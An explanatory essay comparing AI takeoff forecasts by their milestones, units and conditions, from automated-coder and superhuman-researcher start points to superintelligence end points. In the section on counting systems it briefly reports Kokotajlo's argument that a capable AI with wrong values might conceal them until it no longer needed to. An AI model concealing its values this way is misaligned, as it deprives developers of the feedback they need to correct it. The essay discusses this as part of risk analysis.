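# Comparing AI takeoff forecasts that use different milestones and units

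## What a takeoff forecast states

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated level near human ability at AI research to a stated level far above it. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last, or how much AI will improve during it. Forecasters have never agreed on its boundaries. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano used economic growth, defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

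Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* makes a distinction that these definitions don't, between a capabilities takeoff, which is a rise in what AI can do, and an impact takeoff, which is a rise in AI's effect on the world. Regulation or safety concerns can delay an impact takeoff for decades after the capability exists. Forecasts of how AI gets from automating its own research to superintelligence are about capabilities.

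### Why automated research might speed up AI

People do AI research mostly by thinking and typing. They come up with ways to train better systems, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. An AI that can do part of this work adds to the labour available for developing better AI software, and the improved AI that results adds more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, simulates this loop.

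The loop need not keep speeding up, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before only if the extra AI labour more than makes up for this. Otherwise, automation speeds up progress once, and then progress slows again. Forecasters of fast and slow takeoffs disagree mainly about which will happen. Forethought discusses the scepticism of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that the feedback would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Naam (2026) is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

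Labour is also only one input to research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that an AI able to match the best human coders, while running far faster and in many copies, would make the code-writing part of research about 100 times faster. They expected overall software progress to be only about five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

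A developer can get a more capable system from better software or from more hardware. Software here means everything that turns computing power into ability, including algorithms, data and training techniques. Hardware is the computing power itself, usually called compute. The two multiply, so an algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Forecasters call the product effective compute. Developers can put a better algorithm into a training run almost at once, whereas a better chip design helps little until factories have produced the chips in quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this difference as their reason for concentrating on software, and it is why the fastest takeoff forecasts are nearly all about software.

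Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that help from AI was responsible. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The estimate also may not hold for messier work that can't be graded automatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

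A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in labour inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much larger. If software and compute each supplied half of the old growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to contribute three times as much as before for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding software improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises Cotra's rough estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

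Whether AI can take over the rest of the job is a separate question. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research suits current systems unusually well, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and cares little about theory for its own sake. It also cites a figure that Anthropic reports about its AI, Claude, which led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

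### Medians, intervals and orders of magnitude

Forecasters assign probabilities to a range of possible outcomes and then report a few points from that distribution. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below the median. An 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the probability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland show how much the interval can matter. Assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100. That gives roughly one chance in ten to a takeoff of three months or less, and at least one in ten to a takeoff still unfinished at the end of the century. "About one year" describes only the median. The scenario in AI 2027 has to follow a single path, and it runs a little faster than this median, with ASI arriving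 in December 2027.

An order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so two orders are a factor of 100 and four are a factor of 10,000. Ranges in this unit are wider than they look. For example, "one to eight orders of magnitude" means a factor of 10 to 100 million.

### The four parts of a forecast

A takeoff forecast needs a start point, an end point, a unit for measuring the distance between them, and the conditions the forecaster assumes, such as a fixed supply of chips or no government pause. A forecaster who changes any of these will usually get a different number, even if they haven't changed their mind about AI.

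Three headline results show how much the parts of a takeoff forecast can vary. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of about one year from superhuman coder to ASI. Forethought gave a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year. Davidson's compute-centric study of takeoff, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimated a gap of about four orders of magnitude between AI that could do 20% of human cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

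| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Median of about one year | About 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year | Best guess of four orders of magnitude, with one to eight plausible |
| Start point | Superhuman coder | AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company | AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value |
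| End point | ASI, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | No level of ability; an amount of progress | AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Unit | Calendar time | Years of past progress, set against calendar time | Orders of magnitude of effective compute |
| Conditions | Coder arrives in March 2027; training compute does not grow | Compute stays constant; no pauses for human review; recent scaling trends continue | Current methods, scaled up and improved, are enough; compute and spending can grow |

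AI 2027's forecast and Forethought's have different start points, end points and units. Both hold compute fixed, but AI 2027's also fixes the start date. The start points may be fairly close, since Forethought thinks its own is probably nearer to AI 2027's, the superhuman coder, than to AI 2027's next milestone, an AI that matches the best human researcher. AI 2027's forecast ends at superintelligence, whereas Forethought's ends after three years' worth of progress, an amount of improvement that could leave AI short of superintelligence or take it further.

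AI 2027's forecast and Davidson's gap differ in all four parts. Davidson's gap ends at AI that performs cognitive tasks about as well as human professionals, which is far below ASI. He separately guessed that getting from there to ASI would take less than a year. His simulations also let hardware, software and spending grow together. Forethought's paper and the 2023 study also differ in all four parts, although Davidson worked on both.

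A takeoff forecast combines a distance, a time and a probability. The headline number is usually one of these, with the other two fixed, so the headline numbers are not all the same kind of quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed the distance, from coder to ASI, and the probability, at one half, and reported a time. Forethought fixed the distance and the time and reported a probability. Davidson's four orders of magnitude are only a distance. To get a time, he had to simulate how fast developers would cross it, and the median was about three years.

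When people repeat a forecast, its conditions are the easiest part to lose. The AI 2027 team did not settle one of its own conditions until August 2026, when it published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team's supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed the opposite. The team then agreed to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for such a slowdown. If the condition is left out, they seem to be predicting that their own advice will fail.

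The team has also replaced the model behind the one-year median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a somewhat weaker milestone, the full automation of coding, and lets compute grow. After adjusting the model's output by judgment, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years. This forecast may differ from the 2025 median partly because of a change of view, but the starting milestone and conditions also changed, and the headline figures alone don't show how much each change contributed.

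### Why someone would want a count of systems

Davidson lists several reasons to care about the speed of takeoff, including the time it leaves for clear warnings. Another is the number of similar but less dangerous systems developers may build before they build an AI that could threaten humanity's survival. He expects safety research on those earlier systems to be especially useful.

People who study AI risk disagree about how much protection this offers. Some hold that developers get one real chance, because a mistake in the values of a system too capable to correct is permanent, and success with weaker systems may not carry over to it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, briefly states this position. Others expect capability to rise through a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that developers can find faults in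 one and fix them in the next. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo why developers could not keep doing that. He answered that a capable system with the wrong values might conceal them until it no longer needed to, which leaves developers without reliable, fast feedback. He added that several changes of method and many training runs might lie between present systems and superintelligence, and that stopping to redo some of them would take time. The number of runs matters to both camps because each run gives developers another chance to test but also adds a risk that something will go wrong.

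A commenter quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggested that expectations about the size of takeoff might explain much of the difference in optimism between people in the debate.

Neither months nor orders of magnitude directly give the number of chances to learn from one system before building the next. In a one-year takeoff, a developer might train two systems for six months each or twelve for one month each. Four orders of magnitude could come as one 10,000-fold jump, four tenfold steps or about thirteen doublings. Training time and takeoff speed also affect each other. In one version of Forethought's model, developers use part of their software gains to shorten training runs, because long runs would hold up accelerating progress. After the AI 2027 team extended its model to include the training needed to use software improvements, its simulated takeoffs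 slowed down. If developers replace systems quickly enough, nobody will finish testing one before the next is in training. The count that matters to this dispute is therefore the number of systems that stay unchanged long enough for test results to reach the people building their successors.

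## Start points: automated coding, automated research and human-level AI

Forecasters start counting AI systems at different levels of ability. Most start when AI has automated coding or research, but "automated" is ambiguous. A company that says it has automated coding might mean that AI writes nearly all of its code while a few engineers fix the mistakes, or that the engineers could leave without slowing the work. Forecasters try to remove the ambiguity by attaching a test to each milestone, usually a comparison between two imaginary companies.

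### Automated coding

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project gave a more exact definition in December 2025, which compares two versions of a present-day AI company. One has human coders but no AI. The other has the AI but no human coders, and may use 5% of its compute to run the AI. The AI is an AC if the second company gets its coding done as fast as the first.

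Real companies use people and AI together, so human engineers can still be useful when an AI passes the test. This helps explain why Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that AI would be making coding about 20 times faster by the time an AC arrives, even though an AC on its own only has to match the human coders. An AI working alone is slowed by the tasks it does worst. By the time it can match people across the whole job, it is probably far faster than they are at most of it, and a team can use that speed by giving people the remaining tasks.

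AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) is a more demanding milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Only the time taken to finish a task counts, so the agents need not write or think 30 times faster. They must also be able to do the work of other top coders with different specialities. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

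A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need 30,000 agents, which would nominally do as much coding as 900,000 top coders. An AC only has to do the existing staff's coding. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calls SC "somewhat stronger" than AC. Such mild wording for a large difference in labour makes most sense if an AI that can just about do the whole job is already much faster and cheaper than people at most of it.

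### Automated research

Research also requires a skill that forecasters call research taste. In the AI Futures Project's model, it covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has both research taste and coding ability, but the name has referred to two different milestones.

In April 2025, a SAR had to do the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold number of agents as an SC. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project dropped the speed and number requirements. Using 1% of the company's compute, a SAR must now supply as much research taste as the company's human researchers would if they were all as skilled as the best of them. It must also qualify as an AC, using the usual 5% of compute for coding. The compute allowance for taste is smaller because companies currently use less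 human labour to choose experiments than to write code.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described the SAR milestone more loosely, as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This changes the human benchmark from the best person at one company to the best people anywhere. Their SAR dates and those in AI 2027 therefore refer to different systems, and the date under the newer definition can be earlier even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

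Forethought starts from ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". The phrase could cover anything from replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI to replacing them with a million much better ones. Forethought therefore defines it as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. This multiplies research labour by 900 but leaves its quality unchanged. The definition is based on speed of thought, whereas SC is based on the time taken to finish a task. The two can differ if an AI thinks quickly but takes more steps than a person would.

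METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, replaces the yes-or-no test with *f*, the percentage of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and the median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. People do the tasks that AI can't, and Kwa assumes that AI's share takes almost no time, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. That is 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026 and 100 times at 99%. Research also needs compute for experiments, so with compute held fixed, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5 under Kwa's parameter ranges.

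In this model, *f* never reaches 100% because Kwa chose a logistic curve, on which each further increase in effective compute automates a roughly constant fraction of the remaining work. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much, so a small disagreement about the curve leads to a very large one about how much more effective compute the milestone requires.

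Kwa treats the model as a forecast of AC or SAR, without separating coding from research taste, but strictly, 99% automation meets neither test. In the model, work on one task can't make up for neglecting another, so a company that dismissed its staff at 99% would leave the last 1% undone and stop making progress. The AI Futures Project avoids this with a coding curve that levels off at 105%, so AI can do all of the coding at some finite level of ability.

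### Human-level AI

Other start points cover cognitive work in general. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. To test for this, the AI Futures Project imagines bringing the AI to the present day and giving it a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. There might not be enough chips to do all of these jobs at once, so it only has to be able to do any 10% of them at a time, using half of the country's AI compute.

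The test doesn't quite fit the definition. Most remote workers are not top experts, so an employer can automate their jobs with an AI that is only as good as an ordinary employee. An AI could pass the test for 95% of jobs and still fall short of the best lawyers or engineers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older and vaguer term. Davidson's 2023 study uses it to mean AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks, the end point of his four-orders-of-magnitude gap. Small changes in wording can greatly affect forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI academic expected unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but didn't expect all human occupations to become fully automatable until 2116. The project has mostly abandoned the term for this reason, although in its 2026 charts "AGI" means TED-AI.

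### Quality, quantity and cost

The definitions combine how well an AI works, how much work it can do, and how much compute it may use.

| Start point | Quality of work | Speed and number of copies | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Enough to replace the human coders | Enough to match the coders' total output | 5% of the company's |
| SC | The company's top coder | 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times faster | 5% of the company's |
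| SAR, April 2025 | The best human researcher | 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times faster | 5% of the company's |
| SAR, December 2025 | The company's best researcher for taste; the human staff for coding | Enough to match a full staff | 1% for taste, 5% for coding |
| ASARA | The researchers it replaces | 30 systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times faster | No stated share |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Enough for any 10% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI compute |
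| AGI (Davidson) | Human professionals | No stated number | No stated share |

Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers builds an AI that does research as well as the best human researcher, but can afford to run only ten copies, each at human speed. The AI fails the April 2025 SAR test, which requires 30,000 much faster agents, and it doesn't qualify as ASARA for the same reason. It isn't an AC either, because ten copies can't do all the company's coding.

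The December 2025 SAR test is harder to apply. Ten excellent copies might supply all the research taste the company needs if a few senior people effectively choose the experiments for everyone else, but they can't if every team needs good judgment. The AI fails the test either way, because a SAR must also be an AC, but a forecaster who cared only about taste could reasonably count it as a SAR.

The result is different for milestones defined by the percentage of tasks AI can do. Davidson's model treats that percentage separately from the compute available to run the AI, so an AI limited to ten copies could raise the percentage a lot while hardly speeding up research. Kwa's formula would be inaccurate in this case because it assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do, and ten copies would be the bottleneck on almost every such task.

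Speed and number of copies can substitute for each other. Ten copies, each working 100 times faster than a person, could do roughly as much as 1,000 people. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate what a company could run in 2027, they trade copies for speed, counting 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans.

The shortage might not last long. METR models software efficiency as growing fivefold a year and compute as growing 2.6-fold, and assumes that the compute needed to run AI at a given level of capability falls as fast as the compute needed to train it. At those rates, the same share of a company's compute could run 13 times as many copies each year. Ten copies would become 1,000 in a little under two years and 30,000 in just over three. During that time the developer would have a system as capable as its best researcher, but anyone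 who started counting systems at SAR would exclude that system.

### Which milestones imply which

Part of the order follows from the definitions. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that meets the April 2025 definition of a SAR is also an SC, and every SC is an AC. The April 2025 SAR also meets the December 2025 definition, because even with a fifth of its original compute allowance, it could run six agents for each human researcher, each working 30 times faster than a human.

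A superhuman coder (SC) could arrive before or after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as defined in December 2025. The SC needs far more coding capacity than the SAR but can have mediocre research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess was that the first SC's research taste would be at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. The SAR needs to match the best researcher's taste, but only has to match the human staff at coding.

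Forethought places ASARA below the April 2025 SAR because the two match in speed and number of copies, but ASARA's copies are only as able as ordinary researchers. Forethought expects the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones, so it puts its start point nearer to SC. The estimated speed-ups partly support this. Forethought's median estimate is that ASARA would make software progress 8 times faster, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 5 times for SC and 25 times for SAR.

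However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's own breakdown puts ASARA much nearer to SAR. They estimate that making every researcher 30 times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 7, and that having 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of 3, for a total of 21. A workforce with that speed and size is essentially ASARA. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would add a factor of 2.5, but they expect to lose most of this gain because copies of the same AI share blind spots, so the final total is 26. ASARA's place therefore depends on how much extra progress a company would get from a larger workforce of the same quality, and the evidence for that consists of small surveys and guesses.

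TED-AI is also hard to place relative to SAR. If its definition covers AI research, a TED-AI is as good at research as the top experts. But it may use half the country's AI compute to do a tenth of the country's remote jobs, so it might be too expensive to qualify as a SAR. Conversely, a SAR could be poor at accounting or law. The AI Futures Project tracks TED-AI as a milestone for the period after SAR, and describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

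The SC and SAR milestones can also arrive together, in which case forecasts that start at each would start with the same system. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, partly because people have often guessed wrongly about which skills are hard to automate. Engineers and scientists may also need the same skills for planning and for noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. The other possibilities were that the first SC would lack research skills because nobody had built the right training environments (55%), or that closing the gap would need new science (30%).

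### The present-day baseline

The AC, December 2025 SAR and TED-AI tests all evaluate the AI as if it were placed in the present day. By the time such an AI exists, its developer will have more chips, different staff and harder research problems, since researchers will have used up some of the easier ideas. Placing the AI in a present-day company keeps these changes from affecting the standard.

This works only if everyone uses the same date as the present day. In Kwa's inputs, compute grows 2.6-fold and the human research workforce doubles each year. If a reader applies the AC test a year later with updated figures, 5% of the company's compute gives each researcher about 30% more than before, which makes the test slightly easier for the same AI to pass. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly avoided this problem in 2025 by measuring speed-ups against a company that used no AI from after 2024.

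The tests compare AI with people who work without it, but such work is harder to observe now that people at leading companies use AI every day. To estimate how fast they would work without AI, a forecaster has to know how much it helps them. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update cites a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered this too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4 times, which may be too high, since employees tend to overestimate the benefit. Kokotajlo's own median was 2 times. The estimates of human-only speed therefore differ by nearly a factor of four. On Kokotajlo's figure, an AC would have to be about twice as productive to match today's coders with their AI tools as to match them without.

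The AI Futures Project found this problem in its own model. Until August 2026, the model assumed that humans alone had produced the present pace of progress. It therefore underestimated how quickly effective compute was already growing, and so overestimated how much each increase in effective compute had improved AI's abilities. When the model then added the speed-up from AI, it predicted AC too early.

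### Has AI reached human research taste?

SAR and ASARA both depend on research taste, which forecasters have mostly had to estimate by judgment. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead wrote that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on the group's verifiable tasks. The full study came out in October.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research problems. A person or a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coder, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code in every case, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If that attempt took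 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2.

The score measures how little experimental computing a model needs to get a result. Opus 5 scored 1.29 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.33), which is consistent with parity, and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37). An Opus 5.5 attempt cost about $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. Opus 5.5's final results exceeded the experts' by only about 14% of the experts' own lead over a naive solution. The models were also far from 30 times faster than the experts. Their median attempt lasted 48 hours, compared with 67 hours of work for the median human, because both had to wait for experiments.

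The problems were easier to judge than much of real research, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare if both had worked without them. None of the 540 model submissions that the study classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage. The problems may not have called for invention.

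Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem to solve, so they didn't test whether a model can choose a good one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing over 90,000 AI research proposals with the work of human research communities. It found that the models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas those communities pursued. In blind reviews, experts gave their lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly not good ideas that people had missed.

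For SAR, *TasteVal* provides direct evidence about choosing and interpreting experiments but none about setting research directions. Its baseline is the best of a few specialists on each problem, and that specialist may not be as good as a leading company's best researcher. ASARA only has to match the researchers it replaces, so parity with experts comes closer to meeting that milestone, though the speed and number of copies would still have to be established. The result has little bearing on TED-AI or AGI, which cover many other kinds of work.

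AC and SC concern coding, which the study deliberately held constant. Halstead still took the early result as a reason to expect AC sooner, reasoning that if human-level taste is closer than he had thought, human-level coding probably is too. The result also raises the possibility that AI will match the best researchers' taste before it can replace the coders. In that case, AC and SAR would arrive with the same system, because the December 2025 SAR must also be an AC.

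## End points: how far above human ability counts as superintelligence

Each start point compares an AI with people who do the same work. Once an AI is better than the best human, there is no one to compare it with, and "far better than humans" has no obvious cut-off. AI 2027 and its successor set one by measuring the gap between ordinary and outstanding people, then extending it upwards.

This method defines two end points. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is an AI whose lead over the best human AI researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, which puts it well above an AI that equals the top experts (TED-AI).

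### The logarithmic scale

"Twice the lead" means different things on different scales. Suppose the best researcher at a company is worth four median ones. On a linear scale, the best researcher leads the median by three, so a SIAR would lead the best researcher by six and be worth ten median researchers. On a logarithmic scale, steps of equal length multiply by the same factor. The step from the median to the best multiplies by 4, so a step twice as long multiplies by 4 twice, or by 16. A SIAR would then be worth 16 of the best researcher, or 64 median ones.

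In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the value of a researcher's labour on the logarithmic scale because they thought it fitted the spread of ability among AI researchers better than a linear scale. If the best researcher is worth *m* median researchers, their SIAR is worth *m*² of the best or *m*³ of the median. It must also run as fast, and in as many copies, as their superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

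One sentence of Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition is ambiguous. It could mean that the SIAR's lead is two doublings more than the best researcher's, or that it is twice as many doublings. When *m* is 4, the best researcher's lead is two doublings, so both readings give the SIAR four. The readings disagree for most other values of *m*, but Kokotajlo and Lifland square *m* in their calculations, so they evidently mean twice as many.

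Because *m* is cubed, small disagreements about it become large ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which choosing better experiments accounted for 3.25. A SIAR is worth about 34 median researchers if *m* is 3.25 and about 244 if *m* is 6.25.

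The survey also differs slightly from the definition, because respondents estimated the speed of research on a fixed supply of compute. The definition counts only skill and excludes delays caused by a shortage of compute. If such delays hold back excellent researchers more than ordinary ones, the true *m* is higher than either figure.

### Standard deviations

The December 2025 definition uses rarity instead of the value of labour. The AI Futures Project imagines that the process that produced a company's researchers kept producing them without limit, as if on parallel Earths. A forecaster finds the percentage of this population that the AI outperforms, then uses the normal distribution to convert it into standard deviations above the median. The AI is a SIAR if its distance above the best researcher is twice the best researcher's distance above the median. It must also be an Automated Coder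 and stay within the SAR's compute budget.

The median is at zero, so the SIAR's score is three times the best researcher's. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, they are 3.1 standard deviations above the median and the SIAR is at 9.3. If the best researcher is one in a million, they are at 4.75 and the SIAR is at about 14.3.

The population has to be endless because a real one can't be used to distinguish between AIs that outperform everyone in it. In a company of 1,000 people, an AI slightly better than everyone and an AI vastly better than everyone both outperform 100% of the staff. An endless population would also include people who are better than the first AI but worse than the second. But only about one person in 100 billion billion would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so nobody can check what such a person could do. A forecaster has to assume a curve for human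 ability and extend it far beyond the data.

The AI Futures Project's method calculates these standard deviations from a person's rank, so someone who types faster than 99.9% of people scores 3.1, whatever their speed. The usual calculation uses the speed itself. If typists average 40 words a minute with a standard deviation of 10, someone who types 70 is three standard deviations above average. The advantage of using rank is that research ability needs no unit of measurement, only an order from worst to best, whereas the 2025 method requires knowing how many times more valuable one person's work is than another's.

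The two measures agree if ability is lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies the value of labour by the same factor. If the one-in-a-thousand researcher is worth four median ones, that factor is about 1.57, and a researcher 9.3 standard deviations above the median is again worth 64 median ones.

If extreme ability is more common than a lognormal curve implies, the measures give different results. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best people, and they loosely equated this person with a SIAR. Suppose each of a million Earths had one company with 1,000 researchers. The best of these billion researchers would be 6.0 standard deviations above the median. On the 2025 scale, with *m* at 3.25, a tenfold lead roughly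 qualifies as a SIAR. On the December 2025 scale, the same ability falls well short of 9.3 standard deviations.

### Who counts as the median human

Both methods depend on which people the forecaster includes, because the best member of a larger population tends to be more capable. In the lognormal example, each standard deviation multiplies value by 1.57. In a population of a thousand, the best researcher is worth about 4 median researchers and the SIAR is worth about 64. In a population of a million, the best researcher is worth about 8.4 and the SIAR about 600. Increasing only the population size therefore makes the SIAR more than nine times as valuable.

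Adding weaker people to the comparison group also raises the standard, because it lowers the median even if the best person stays the same. The April 2025 definition of ASI compares the AI with the best and median professionals across a whole field, whereas the SIAR comparison covers one company's staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If the difference is threefold and the best researcher has four times the taste of the company's median researcher, that person has 12 times the taste of the median researcher worldwide. The required lead over the best researcher is the square of this ratio, so it rises from 16 times to 144 times.

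That ninefold increase is about four-fifths of the step from SAR to SIAR on a logarithmic scale. It fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that changing from company to field would add a bit less than one such step. They added half a step for extending the AI's ability from research to every other cognitive task.

Comparing an AI with each profession's actual members creates a further problem for ASI, because professions differ in size and in how strictly they select people. If two professions drew equally able people but one had a thousand members and the other a million, ASI would require a score of 9.3 in the first and 14.3 in the second. If a profession accepted only the most talented applicants, its median member might be nearly as good as its best, and an AI would then need only a small lead to count as superintelligent.

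The AI Futures Project therefore adopted the same population for every profession in December 2025. Its median professional is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. This probably makes the standard stricter for selective professions, since a typical SAT-taker with a mathematician's training would be a weaker mathematician than the typical real one. The definition doesn't make clear whether the best human also comes from this hypothetical population or is the best person who actually exists.

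The project also changed the range of tasks, which in the 2025 definition was every cognitive task. The newer definition covers the same 95% of US remote jobs as the TED-AI test, but the AI must do them at the superintelligent level.

### Looser definitions

Most definitions of superintelligence have no such formula. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a result). They sensibly exclude problems on which humans already perform close to the best possible, since no AI can greatly outplay a careful adult at noughts and crosses, for example.

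"Greatly" and "much" don't specify an amount, and neither does "vastly superhuman", another common description of where takeoff ends. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland first describe takeoff as the time from a superhuman coder to "wildly superhuman" capabilities, before they define ASI. Two forecasters who use such phrases can agree about what every future system will be able to do and still give different dates for superintelligence.

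*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts, rather than individuals, at virtually all tasks. In its illustration, tens of thousands of experts work on one problem for ten years, and the ASI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only technology available in 2010, since people with unlimited access to newer tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

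This definition lets quantity make up for quality. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. On a problem that divides easily into parts, many fast copies might outperform the experts even if no copy were better than the best of them. Conversely, one copy of an AI far better than any human might still do worse than a whole research field on a problem that needs a lot of routine work. Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, extra copies can't make the quality of an AI's work superhuman.

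In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests an end point based almost entirely on the number of AIs: the year when the world has enough computing power to run ten billion AIs that can each do virtually all human cognitive tasks. He chose it to mark the time when AI's collective cognitive ability significantly exceeds humanity's, though no single AI has to be better than a human professional.

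| End point | Human comparison | Lead required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAR, April 2025 | Best and median researchers at one company | Twice the best researcher's lead, on a logarithmic scale | AI research |
| SIAR, December 2025 | The same, within an endless population | Twice the best researcher's lead, in standard deviations | AI research |
| ASI, April 2025 | Best and median professionals in the field | Twice the best professional's lead | Every cognitive task |
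| ASI, December 2025 | Best human, and the median SAT-taker after training | Twice the best human's lead, in standard deviations | 95% of US remote jobs |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Better work in perhaps a tenth of the time | Virtually all |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Humans | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares | Any human | "Much more capable" | Almost all prediction and steering with room for improvement |

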